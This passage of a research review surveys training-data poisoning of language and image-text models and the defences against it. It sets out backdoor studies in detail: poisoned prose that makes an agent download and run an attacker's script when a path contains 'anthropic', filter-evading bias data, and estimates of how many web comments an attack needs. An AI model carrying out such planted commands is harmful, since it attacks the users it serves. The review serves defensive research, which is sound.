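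Graf and colleagues measured a milder harm, a preference for one company over another. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to the attacker's version of a new sentence than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A clean model with 1.3 billion parameters did so 52.5% of the time. This rose by 19 percentage points with poison at 0.1% of tokens and by 11 points at 0.001%. After instruction tuning on clean data, the shifts shrank to 2.6 and 2.3 points respectively.

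In the smallest model, about 40% of the shift survived instruction tuning, compared with less than 15% in the two largest. If that trend continued, such comments would hardly affect large commercial models. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend for a more dangerous behaviour.

One study trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison at 0.1%. Three stages of clean post-training then turned each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a string of characters that never occurs in normal text. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything.

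The team ran each finished agent 32 times on every prompt and counted an attack as successful if at least one run produced the hostile command. With the file path as the trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With the rare string, the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The rate per run would be lower, but an agent that works all day gives an attacker many chances.

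The form of the poisoned documents made a big difference. Those that showed an assistant obeying the trigger in a conversation achieved only 3.2% in the largest model with the file path, while the 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software update. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training teaches an agent how to use its tools but doesn't correct a false belief about what a certain path requires. This might also explain why Graf and colleagues' results differ, since ordinary chat data may well affect whether a model favours one company but will hardly affect a rule about file paths. Nobody has tested this explanation across both settings.

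At 0.1%, the poison amounted to about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tested much smaller amounts, using the rare string and the largest model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the backdoor still worked on 1.4% of prompts. However, this result comes from a single training run, and in a run with twenty times as much poison, the backdoor worked on only 0.8% of prompts.

The table converts these amounts into comments, using Graf and colleagues' figures. The number for company preferences assumes about 50 tokens per comment.

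| Effect | Model | Poisoned documents | Comments to post | Random pages to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | up to 13 billion parameters, after pretraining | 250 | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| Company preference shifted by 11 points (Graf and colleagues) | 1.3 billion, after pretraining | about 10,000 | 250,000 | 8 million |
| Hostile command on 1.4% of prompts, rare string (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion, after post-training | 2,500 | 63,000 | 1.9 million |
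| Hostile command on 92.7% of prompts, file path (Hu and colleagues) | 4 billion, after post-training | about 500,000 | 13 million | 380 million |

The conversion is more plausible for the hostile commands than for the gibberish, because the commands are written in ordinary prose and average only about 200 tokens per document, short enough for a comment. Thirteen million comments with the same message would probably attract attention, but sixty thousand, each on a different website, might not. Nobody has yet measured how well the file path, which worked much better than the rare string, works at the lower amounts.

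### What a theory of poisoning predicts

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, asked how much a model's general quality suffers when a share ε of its training data is bad. They measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ, between a poisoned model and a clean one that is otherwise the same. In their own training runs, it roughly followed a power law,

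Δ ≈ C·ε^a,

in which the exponent a was not a whole number.

That is odd, because a simple argument gives a = 2. If the training objective changes smoothly with ε, a small amount of poison shifts the model's parameters in proportion to ε. The clean model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero, so a small shift raises the loss in proportion to the square of the shift. A tenth of the poison would then raise the loss by a hundredth as much.

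The explanation that Halder and colleagues propose starts from the fact that rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information in some data. A learner that cuts off values above a threshold τ loses some of this information but also limits what a poisoned example can do. They worked this out exactly for a regression model with P parameters and D examples, in which the chance of a value above t is t^(−q). When P and D grow in a fixed ratio, the damage is

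Δ ≈ K·τ^(−q) + C′·ε·τ².

The first term is the information lost, and the second is the harm from the poison. Their sum is smallest when they are of similar size, which happens at τ ∝ ε^(−1/(q+2)) and gives Δ ∝ ε^(q/(q+2)). When there is far more data than parameters, the same kind of balance gives Δ ∝ ε^(2−2/q).

For q = 2, the exponent is ½ with a fixed ratio and 1 with plentiful data, so cutting the poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. When the ratio is fixed, each parameter depends on only a few examples, so a single poisoned one can dominate it. Plentiful data dilutes the poison because clean examples outnumber it everywhere.

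This result is compatible with Souly and colleagues' because the two studies measured different things. Halder and colleagues measured quality on clean text and did not test any backdoor. If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the dataset grows, ε shrinks, and under either formula the damage to that quality fades away. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did not fade, but a backdoored model can still do well on clean text. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model, so a developer who checks only general quality could miss a backdoor entirely.

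The theory may still offer a clue to why so few documents are enough. Poison does the most harm where there are few clean examples to outweigh it, and there are no clean examples of a trigger that never occurs in normal text. This is only an analogy, because the formulas describe a simplified regression model, and Halder and colleagues need further assumptions to connect them to language models. They also used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do, tested nothing close to 0.00016%, and warn that the law may not hold at very small shares.

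### Poison that looks like good data

If a filter could recognise poison by its content, it would matter less where the data came from, but the filter would have to be very good. If it catches a share r of the poison, the attacker has to place 1/(1 − r) times as many documents to get the same amount through. At 90%, the 6,300 comments become 63,000, which software could still post.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) designed poisoned data to get past such filters. They gave a language model about 52,000 everyday prompts and asked for short answers, with a hidden instruction to write with love for one target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Then they deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target. They also had GPT-5.1 mini rate each answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target and kept only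 those that scored zero every time.

The remaining answers look harmless. For example, one answer in the pro-British dataset explains what an API is with the words "A software intermediary." But when the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these answers and asked it 50 times, in varying words, to name its favourite country, leader or religion, it often named the target. Models fine-tuned on answers written without the hidden instruction almost never did.

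The team tried eleven defences, some of which gave the defender help that no real defender would have. In one, GPT-5.1 mini screened the data, given a full description of the attack, including the target. In another, it paraphrased every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 still named the target, compared with a control that removed 10% of the data at random.

| Target | Random removal | Informed screening | Rewriting |
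|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The word-frequency filters and the screening models each flagged at most 6% of the poison, about the same share as in clean data. But both caught every example of a conventional backdoor that depended on an odd trigger word. A classifier the team trained on real samples of the poison stopped the attack for Stalin in GPT-4.1 mini but not for the other three targets.

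The screening result partly reflects how the team built the dataset. GPT-5.1 mini had already removed everything it found suspicious, so it was unlikely to find much the second time. The rewriting result is harder to explain away, because rewriting should disturb any hidden pattern in word choice. Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn in pretraining to associate certain subtle phrasings with the target, but they have not identified the features responsible.

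This attack would be hard to carry out through web comments. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned. When the team mixed in clean data, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than their number, the reverse of what Souly and colleagues found. The attack mainly threatens someone who takes a whole fine-tuning dataset from a supplier.

Smaller amounts of innocent-looking poison can escape filters too. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied datasets built from public contributions. Their attacker submits ordinary maths questions, plus requests for a question on a topic such as linear algebra, each answered with one of the submitted questions. This teaches the model to reveal questions that other people contributed. With 50 poisoned examples added to about 5,000 clean ones, the share of other people's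 questions that the attacker could recover almost word for word rose from 2.38% to 8.84% in one model. The best filter they tried scored 0.378 on F1, a measure that combines the share of poison caught with the share of flagged examples that are poison. A perfect filter would score 1.

### Comparing pictures with captions

Filters have done much better on images with text. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that poisoned examples must pull the model in the same direction to have any effect, which should leave traces across the dataset even when each example looks fine by itself.

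Their program converts every image and text into vectors with CLIP. For each pair, it finds the ten pairs with the most similar images and checks whether their texts are also similar. It then finds the ten pairs with the most similar texts and checks their images. If an attacker gives a photograph of a dog a caption about apples, the photograph stands out because most similar captions belong to pictures of apples. The program also looks for phrases that recur unusually often and for phrases whose removal makes a text more like the texts of similar images.

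This gives six measurements per pair. No single measurement exposes every attack, and unusual but untampered examples can also get extreme values. The program therefore ranks all pairs in several ways and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking. It works out from the data how many pairs to remove, because a real defender doesn't know how many are poisoned.

Across 19 published attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. In models trained on the filtered data, 13 of the 19 attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time.

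TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than with no filter. When Li and colleagues let an attacker who knew the method vary the wording of the poison, using two alternative phrasings cut the share of poison removed from 100% to 12.67% for one attack. TraceGuard also discarded 5% to 20% of the data when the datasets contained no poison.

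For web-scale data, TraceGuard's most serious weakness is how much poison it needs to detect an attack. Li and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for one attack, BadCLIP++, and TraceGuard missed it at all four rates they tried below 5%. The attacks that Carlini and colleagues ran on LAION-400M each changed 0.00025% of the images. Li and colleagues did not test rates that low, but a filter that depends on poisoned examples forming a visible group may find nothing at them.

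### Why one filter finds what another misses

*Phantom Transfer* and *TraceGuard* reach such different conclusions mainly because their poisoned data differs. Many attacks on image-text models pair an image with text that describes something else, and a filter can compare the two. The answers in *Phantom Transfer* are mostly correct and suit their questions. The bias is spread thinly across thousands of answers, so no single answer contains a mismatch that a filter could detect.

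The surrounding data also helps TraceGuard, because it looks for a small group that differs from a mostly clean majority. The main *Phantom Transfer* datasets had no clean majority. Draganov and colleagues also designed their poison to evade filters, while most of the 19 attacks were published before TraceGuard existed. Li and colleagues' results also got worse when they allowed the attacker to adapt. The 98.4% is therefore best read as a result against attackers who don't know about the filter.

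Content filters are still worth using because they stop crude attacks and make others harder to carry out, but they can't replace knowledge of the source. A sentence that praises Citroën reads the same whether the article's author wrote it or a program posted it as a comment, which is why Graf and colleagues suggest, among other things, treating comments separately from the rest of a page. In *Phantom Transfer*, an honest record of how the supplier produced the answers would have exposed the attack by including the hidden instruction.

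## What has gone wrong in practice when systems relied on one source?

The best-documented failures began with people who meant well. To judge how much any of them harmed AI, we need to know what someone published, whether a model learned from it, and whether that changed the model's behavior. Many chatbots also search the web while they answer, so a false page can cause a wrong answer without being in the training data, and the effect ends once the search stops returning that page. In most of the cases below, we know little beyond what people published.

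### An encyclopedia in imitation Scots

Between 2013 and 2020, an American teenager who could not speak Scots made over 100,000 edits to the Scots Wikipedia, which had only about 60,000 pages. According to the news site Verdict, the teenager acted in good faith but translated English articles word by word, often wrongly, leaving English sentences scattered with Scots words. *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020), an article from the Scots Language Centre, attributes about 20,000 articles to the teenager. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) gives a higher figure, half of all articles, but includes those the teenager only edited.

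Some Scots speakers had complained for years, but the clean-up began only after a Reddit post drew wide attention in 2020. Dumps made before then still contain the imitation Scots, and the survey warns researchers about those dumps and any tools built on them.

*ParaNames* (2022), which presents a multilingual collection of names, notes that Google used this text to train Multilingual BERT. Nobody seems to have measured how it affected the model's Scots. Doing so would require training a second model on a similar amount of genuine Scots, which would be hard to find.

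### Translations that nobody checked

Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied Greenlandic, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia and began by deleting what was there. The edition had about 1,500 articles, and Wehr guesses that only one or two Greenlanders had ever written for it, according to Judah's *Ranljivi jeziki so obsojeni na počasno smrt*, the Slovenian version of an article for *MIT Technology Review*. More and more of the text came from machine translation, including strings of letters that weren't words, and one article gave Canada's population as 41.

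Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias told Judah that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition in Inuktitut, a Canadian language related to Greenlandic, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of pages contained several machine-generated sentences.

The fear is that a translation program trained on bad articles translates worse, and that well-meaning people then use it to write more articles. Judah has fairly good evidence that models depend on these Wikipedia editions. By one estimate, Wikipedia supplied more than half of the 2020 training data for translation models in some African languages with millions of speakers. This feedback loop is plausible, but Judah says nobody has verified data on how serious the problem is, largely because companies keep their training data secret.

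A test in Taiwan shows how hard it is to trace a bad answer to its cause. At a workshop on Seediq, an indigenous language, the organisers asked the chatbot Grok to consult the Seediq Wikipedia and translate a paragraph from Chinese. Speakers could understand the result, but it mixed features of different dialects. Seediq has four dialect communities that share one language label. The test didn't show what Grok had learned in training, and Diff's *The First Step Toward Ethical AI Edit* (2026), a report on Wikimedia's community blog, says that without more experiments the team couldn't tell whether the vague request or Grok's way of looking things up caused the problem.

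### Why nothing outvotes the mistakes

Kevin Scannell, who develops software for endangered languages, told Judah that developers give language models raw text and no grammar or dictionary. If an English article contains an invented word, the model will mostly learn the right one, because millions of other pages use it. In Greenlandic, the training text may not contain the right word at all. German researchers found in 2022 that Wikipedia was the only easily accessible source of online text for 27 languages.

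Small editions also have few people to catch mistakes. Diff's *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), the write-up of a talk by someone who builds tools for such editions, reports that in May 2026 the Gujarati Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles, 84 editors active in the past month and three administrators. English Wikipedia has rules for quickly deleting AI-generated text and volunteers to enforce them, but 84 people can't enforce such rules across a whole encyclopedia.

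A bad Wikipedia edition can also affect which other pages a developer collects. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) point out that the developers of CCNet, a widely used program for sorting Common Crawl by language, trained its language classifier on Wikipedia. If the Scots in that training text is fake, the classifier may well accept fake Scots and reject genuine Scots, though the paper includes no test of this. Tatariya and colleagues had a similar problem when they wanted to check whether each edition was in the right language, because most classifiers that cover all of Wikipedia's languages were trained on Wikipedia.

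They therefore used cruder filters on every edition except English. One removed text in the wrong alphabet, another removed exact copies, and a third removed near-copies. Together the filters removed 29% of all articles and 12% of the characters. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% of its articles to the exact-copy filter alone, and many of those contained only a single word meaning "Reference". Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has one of the largest Wikipedias, and a bot wrote nearly all of it. The near-copy filter removed 80% of its 6.1 million articles.

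To test whether the removed text was useful, the team trained small models for 50 languages on the full and filtered editions and compared how well they sorted texts by topic. Filtering made little difference to most scores. It improved the Cebuano model by 12% but made the model for Acehnese, an Indonesian language, worse by about as much. The Acehnese edition had only 13,000 articles before filtering, and even repetitive text may help when there is so little else.

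Small editions aren't always bad. Of the languages with the fewest resources, 113 had editions in the best of the team's four quality groups. However, the groups are based mainly on repetition and text in the wrong alphabet. An article in imitation Scots uses the right alphabet and needn't resemble any other article, so it would pass all three filters.

### Two accounts and 1.5 million articles

The Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia is the best case for tracing an error from publication to a model's behaviour. It has more articles than the edition in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language shared by Arab countries. In *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation*, Alshahrani, Haroon and colleagues (2024) found that two accounts had created 95.6% of its 1.62 million articles. The users produced more than a million articles by running simple English templates through Google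 Translate, and they did not check the results. Nearly half of the edition's articles have fewer than 50 words.

Wikipedia's records list almost all of these articles as written by humans, because the two accounts that created them belonged to registered users, not declared bots. Both users were also administrators of the edition, with the power to delete bad articles, until Wikimedia's global administrators removed their rights in May 2020.

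The edition has since gone into training data. *Nile-Chat* (2025), which presents language models for Egyptian Arabic, lists the September 2024 Wikipedia dump, with about 80 million words, among its sources. It also used 439 million words of Egyptian Arabic from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web dataset. *Jais 2* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic models, used the edition to prepare examples for translating long documents.

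In an earlier paper, *Performance Implications of Using Unrepresentative Corpora in Arabic Natural Language Processing*, Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues (2023) measured an effect on behaviour, though in small models built for the purpose. They trained one model on each of three Arabic editions and gave each model 160 sentences with a missing word, such as "Cairo is the capital of ___". They counted an answer as right if the missing word was among the model's ten best guesses.

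| Edition | Articles | Words (millions) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 1,197,467 | 258.7 | 43.1% |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1,616,530 | 65.6 | 8.1% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6,426 | 0.7 | 0% |

The paper attributes the poor Egyptian score to the translated articles, but its comparison can't separate bad text from too little text as the cause. The standard edition has four times as many words, and the Moroccan model, trained on a small edition written mostly by people, got nothing right.

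Another of the paper's experiments is a better test because it hardly changed the amount of text. The team removed all bot-written articles from the standard edition, which were 40% of the articles but only about 3% of the words. The score rose from 43.1% to 45.6%, or four more sentences out of 160. With fifty guesses allowed, the gain was ten sentences. This suggests that the bot-written articles did slight harm, or at least no good, but the experiment covered only bots in one edition, not the Egyptian translations.

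Ordinary tests may also miss the damage, because many come from Wikipedia too. *Flores*, a standard test of translation programs, consists of sentences from Wikipedia with translations into many languages. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that when researchers replaced those translations with ones by GPT-4o mini, most translation programs scored higher and some changed places in the ranking. The experiment only simulated a contaminated test, but it suggests that if machine translations got into the real one, programs would score higher for resembling them.

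### Claims that become their own source

A mistake in a large Wikipedia edition can survive if it gains a citation. In 2008, an American student added a joke to English Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and Wikipedia's editors later cited one of them as the source for it. This is *circular sourcing*, in which a claim moves from Wikipedia to the press and comes back with what looks like independent support. The joke had been online for about six years when *The New Yorker* reported on it in 2014.

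Wikipedia dumps from those years that kept the edit would have included the name, and so would web crawls of the newspapers. A training set that combined both would have contained the claim several times, all originating with one student. But nobody appears to have traced this claim through a particular training set or tested whether it changed a model's output about coatis.

AI can now supply a false citation without a newspaper's involvement. The Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with chatbots and then check the results. Punto Informatico's *Le traduzioni AI inondano Wikipedia di informazioni false* describes a translated article on the La Bourdonnaye family that cited a specific book page that didn't mention the family. In response, Wikipedia's editors agreed to block any of the association's translators who received four warnings for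 unverifiable content within six months.

*Ten thousand translated articles* (Diff, 2026), by the association's founder, reports a study of 119 of the association's articles. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication, and 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning of the original. These figures cover errors the translators caught, so they don't measure how many were published. They also aren't evidence that any model learned from the published articles.

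### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that republish material from Russian state media and Telegram channels in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated in early 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites have few human readers, and the project suggested that they might be intended for the crawlers that collect text for AI.

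Two audits in 2025 reached very different conclusions about how well this works. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread the claim. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in about 33% of answers. In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues asked four chatbots their own set of questions and found false claims in only 5% of answers. In the same study, 8% of answers mentioned a Pravda site, mostly to dispute what it said.

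The audits used different chatbots and different questions, so both figures may be right. NewsGuard's leading and malicious prompts make a false answer more likely, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to what ordinary users see. Alyukov and colleagues also noticed that the Pravda sites turned up mainly for questions about subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. This is much the same weakness as in Greenlandic, since one publisher can supply most of the text on a narrow enough subject.

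Neither audit shows that the network changed a model through training. When a chatbot links to a Pravda article, it found the article by searching. When it repeats a claim without a link, it could have picked it up from Russian state media, Telegram or any site that copied them. To show that training had an effect, researchers would need to turn off search and compare models trained with and without the network's pages.

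### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a service meant to corrupt training data, began in January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to poisoned data, mainly code with hard-to-spot logic errors. Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, reports that five people were involved. The Register reports in *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* that its informant, who asked to remain anonymous, worked for a major US technology company.

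The organisers were encouraged by research Anthropic had published the previous October, which they took to show that a few malicious documents can degrade a model's quality. But the 250 documents in that research, by Souly and colleagues, planted a backdoor that responds to a trigger. Code with scattered mistakes has no trigger, so to make a model program worse in general, it would have to compete with all the working code in the training data, and the attacker's share of that data matters a great deal.

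An early critic on the organisers' own side, a forum user called algernon (2026), tried the service and called it ineffective. The developer Gergely Nagy, who wrote the tarpit Iocaine, uses the same name online. The organisers had asked website owners to store the service's responses, and algernon objected that serving one stored text to millions of crawler visits wouldn't poison anything. The objection is sound, since curation pipelines usually remove exact copies.

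Iocaine is instead meant to make scraping unprofitable by feeding crawlers nonsense (Alden, 2026, *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*). Nagy told Ars Technica, in *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*, that Iocaine got rid of about 94% of the bot traffic to his site. That reduction benefits the site's owner whether or not any model is trained on the nonsense.

Some of Poison Fountain's output has reached Common Crawl, though Zhang and colleagues found none in the part of FineWeb they searched. No one has shown that any model has trained on Poison Fountain's code, or that any model writes worse programs because of it.

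The campaign's Reddit community wants to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026). Even if it succeeds, that figure will measure only what the sites send out, and crawlers can easily discard that much data.

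## What can integrity checks guarantee, and what do they cost?

An attacker who buys a lapsed domain can tamper with a dataset only because clients can't tell that the pictures have changed. A maintainer can fix this by publishing a cryptographic hash of every picture alongside its address and caption. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied.

### How the check works

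The maintainer downloads each item xᵢ, computes its hash hᵢ = H(xᵢ), and adds hᵢ to the index. A client who later visits the same address receives a file xᵢ′, which may differ from xᵢ. The client computes H(xᵢ′) and keeps the file only if the result equals hᵢ.

The team suggested SHA-256 for H. It turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and nobody knows a feasible way to construct a different file with the same result. If the hashes match, the client has exactly the file that the maintainer hashed. This holds whether an attacker bought the domain, hacked the website or altered the file on its way across the network. The attacker can still make a picture fail the check and drop out of the dataset, but can't replace it with another.

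The check accepts only the picture that the maintainer hashed. It therefore keeps a picture that was already malicious at that point, and it rejects the correction if the website's owner later replaces a faulty picture with the right one.

Ideally, the maintainer computes the hashes at the first download, but LAION computed them for LAION-5B only in early 2023, after Carlini and colleagues had described the attack. LAION had deleted the pictures after scoring them, so it presumably hashed later copies. If someone swapped a picture between the scoring and the hashing, the list contains the hash of the replacement. Clients who check the hashes are therefore protected against changes since early 2023, but can't be sure they have the picture that CLIP compared with the caption.

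### The price of insisting on identical files

Carlini and colleagues had the original Conceptual Captions 3M (CC-3M) images, downloaded in 2018, and tried all 3.3 million URLs again in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million of them matched their original hashes because the other 1.8 million had changed in some way.

A client that rejected every picture whose hash had changed would have kept a third of CC-3M, compared with 88% without the check. Nearly all of the rejected pictures were probably harmless. Websites recompress, crop and resize pictures or upload sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. The team estimated that $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.08% of the dataset, or about 2,600 pictures. The client would lose nearly 700 pictures for each one that an attacker could replace at that scale.

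By August 2022, the CLIP vectors of 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had shifted. If they shifted because the pictures changed at the source, exact hashes would have rejected at least 45% of the dataset in under a year.

The loss is probably uneven too, because a website that recompresses its pictures changes all of them at once. A client might lose most product photos from one large shop and none from a neglected blog. Someone with billions of pairs may be able to accept that. For a small dataset, losing two thirds of the pairs could easily do more damage than the attack the check prevents, especially since no one is yet known to have carried out such an attack.

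### Hashes that tolerate small changes

A *perceptual hash* is meant to stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A typical program shrinks the picture to a tiny greyscale version and records the broad pattern of light and dark as a short string of bits. Two pictures count as the same if their hashes differ by only a few bits. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, which would let a client keep many of the pictures that fail an exact check.

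The tolerance also helps attackers, who can start with the picture they want the model to learn and adjust its pixels until its broad pattern matches that of the original. The program that computes the hash is public, so they can test every adjustment before uploading anything. Carlini and colleagues didn't try this, but they cite earlier work on fooling perceptual hashes and conclude that switching to such hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attacks they describe. An attacker who only wants to add a faint mark to an existing picture may not need to make any further adjustments, since the hash is designed to ignore small changes.

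Perceptual hashes still seem useful for detecting accidental changes. They would normally detect a replacement such as the domain squatter's advertisement in CC-3M, because nobody had tried to make the advertisement resemble the missing pictures.

### Hashes that protected nobody

Before the paper, LAION had published a version of LAION-5B with hashes, but it had computed them from the text of each URL and caption. Split-view poisoning changes neither, so these hashes would have matched whatever image the URL returned.

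PubFig and FaceScrub, the two oldest datasets in the survey, had hashes of the pictures, but their maintainers offered no official download program, and people relied on third-party scripts. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular scripts for each dataset. One FaceScrub script checked the hashes by default. One PubFig script came with a separate checking script that the user had to remember to run. The other ten did not check the hashes.

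These are mundane mistakes, and I would expect them to matter more in practice than any weakness in SHA-256.

### What publishers do now

Six of the ten datasets now have SHA-256 hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the most widely used download program. Its users no longer have to write code for this, but they must turn the option on. MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC came out after the first version of the paper, and none had hashes when the team checked.

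LAION's hashes were intended to keep bad pictures out, but they also helped to find some that had been in the index from the start, which the ordinary check would have accepted. When LAION prepared the cleaned Re-LAION-5B in 2024, two child protection organisations gave it lists totalling about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and their addresses. LAION compared these with the hashes it had computed in 2023 and could remove suspect links without opening any of them. According to Heise's *RE-LAION-5B*, the new index again pairs each address with a hash of the image file. Nobody seems to have published how many of its pictures still match their hashes.

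Hashes have few drawbacks for stored copies, because the files aren't supposed to change. Common Crawl's *CDXJ Index* documents a hash for the contents of every page capture, recorded in both the index and the stored record. For example, the October 2025 crawl captured Common Crawl's "get started" page twice, two days apart, and the two captures have different hashes. Anyone who downloads a record can recompute its hash to check whether the file was damaged during the download.

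Common Crawl computes each page's hash and stores both copies of it, one in the page's record and one in the index. An intruder who could rewrite the record and the index could replace the page and its hash together. The hash also can't directly verify text that a curation pipeline has extracted from the page, because the extracted text has a different hash. To check a FineWeb document against Common Crawl, a user would have to fetch the original record and repeat the extraction.

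Many clients get their datasets from Hugging Face, a company that hosts public models and datasets. Its storage system, Xet, splits files into chunks and identifies both chunks and files by their hashes, as *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains. A draft technical standard, IETF's *XET* (2025), lists integrity checking as one purpose of this design. The *Hub Python Library documentation* describes a separate command that compares downloaded files with the hashes on Hugging Face's site. By default, this command only warns about missing or extra files.

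Users don't always know that such hashes exist. On the page for Dolma, the predecessor of Dolma 3, jwkirchenbauer asked for a list of hashes because large parallel downloads were otherwise hard to verify (*File checksums*). A Hugging Face employee replied that each file's name in storage was already its SHA-256 hash.

Croissant, a format for describing datasets so that programs can load them, has a field for each file's SHA-256 hash. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) makes the field optional but strongly recommends it for datasets with fixed versions. It advises against hashes for files that are still changing, since every update would cause an error. Several of the specification's examples contain values of 32 or 40 hexadecimal digits, which are too short for SHA-256, so a program that checked files against them would reject the correct files.

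A Croissant hash covers a file, and for a distributed dataset that file may be only the index. The hash then protects the image URLs and captions but not the images, much like LAION's early hashes.

### Does it matter which hash function a publisher uses?

Common Crawl uses SHA-1, an older hash function with known weaknesses. LAION's account of its re-release mentions SHA-1 and the even older MD5, while Carlini and colleagues report SHA-256 for the LAION datasets. How much the weaknesses of the older functions matter depends on when the attacker acts.

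To pass an integrity check, someone who buys a lapsed domain needs a malicious picture with the same hash as the original, which somebody else made. Finding a file with a given SHA-1 hash is still considered infeasible, according to GNU's manual for the hashing program *sha1sum*, so even this old function gives good protection against the buyer.

An attacker who already owned the website when the maintainer visited has an easier task, because they can prepare two different files with the same hash (a *collision*), show the harmless one to the maintainer and serve the other to clients. Researchers published a SHA-1 collision in February 2017. In *SHA256 or SHA-256?*, a thread among developers of web-archive software begun by nclarkekb (2022), one participant described how an attacker could store one version of a page in an archive that removes duplicates by hash, then publish a different version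 that the archive would wrongly treat as a duplicate.

Participants also proposed storing several hashes per record, so that an archive could move to a stronger function without breaking older software. The file standard that web archives use didn't allow this at the time. A maintainer starting a new dataset has no older software to support and might as well use SHA-256.

### Making a false edit last longer

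Hashes can't stop frontrunning, but the curator can make it harder for an attacker to get a short-lived edit into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to do this for Wikipedia.

One is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article's turn will come. Suppose the copying takes 24 hours and editors remove a malicious edit after Δ = 2.5 hours, the team's average for English Wikipedia. The edit gets into the snapshot only if the program copies the article during those 2.5 hours, so the chance that it stays out is

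1 − Δ/24 = 1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.896.

The team rounds this slightly differently and says that random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

The fairer comparison for the remaining 10% is the 32% of unwanted edits that last more than an hour. By that measure, random order would prevent roughly two thirds of successful attacks. The team thought an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles with no defence in place, but that figure is less suitable for comparison because it was deliberately cautious.

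Edits also vary widely around the average. Half disappear within five minutes and would almost never be copied, but one in ten survives for more than a day. If an attacker makes an edit that lasts this long just before copying starts, it gets into the snapshot whatever the copying order. Most of the remaining risk therefore comes from edits that editors are slow to notice.

An attacker with enough accounts could also keep restoring the falsehood until the program copied it. Ten edits lasting 2.5 hours each would cover the whole day. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed nobody does this when they calculated their figure.

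They also propose copying the articles, holding the snapshot for a while, and applying any corrections made in the meantime before releasing it. By the team's figures, extending the wait from five minutes to a day would let editors reverse 90% of unwanted edits before release, instead of 50%. The curator should accept corrections only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to delete true statements or restore false ones.

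Holding the snapshot seems the better choice. A day's delay hardly matters for a file that comes out at most twice a month, and the method works even if the attacker knows exactly when copying happens. It would also suit Wikimedia's newer exports, which draw on a stored table and so have no queue of articles to shuffle.

Neither method helps much where few people check edits. An attacker can choose an article that gets little attention or a language with few moderators. The 90% figure covers only English Wikipedia edits that somebody eventually reversed. The imitation Scots articles stayed up for years, so waiting a day would not have kept them out. A subtle change that looks reasonable to a human reader could last just as long.

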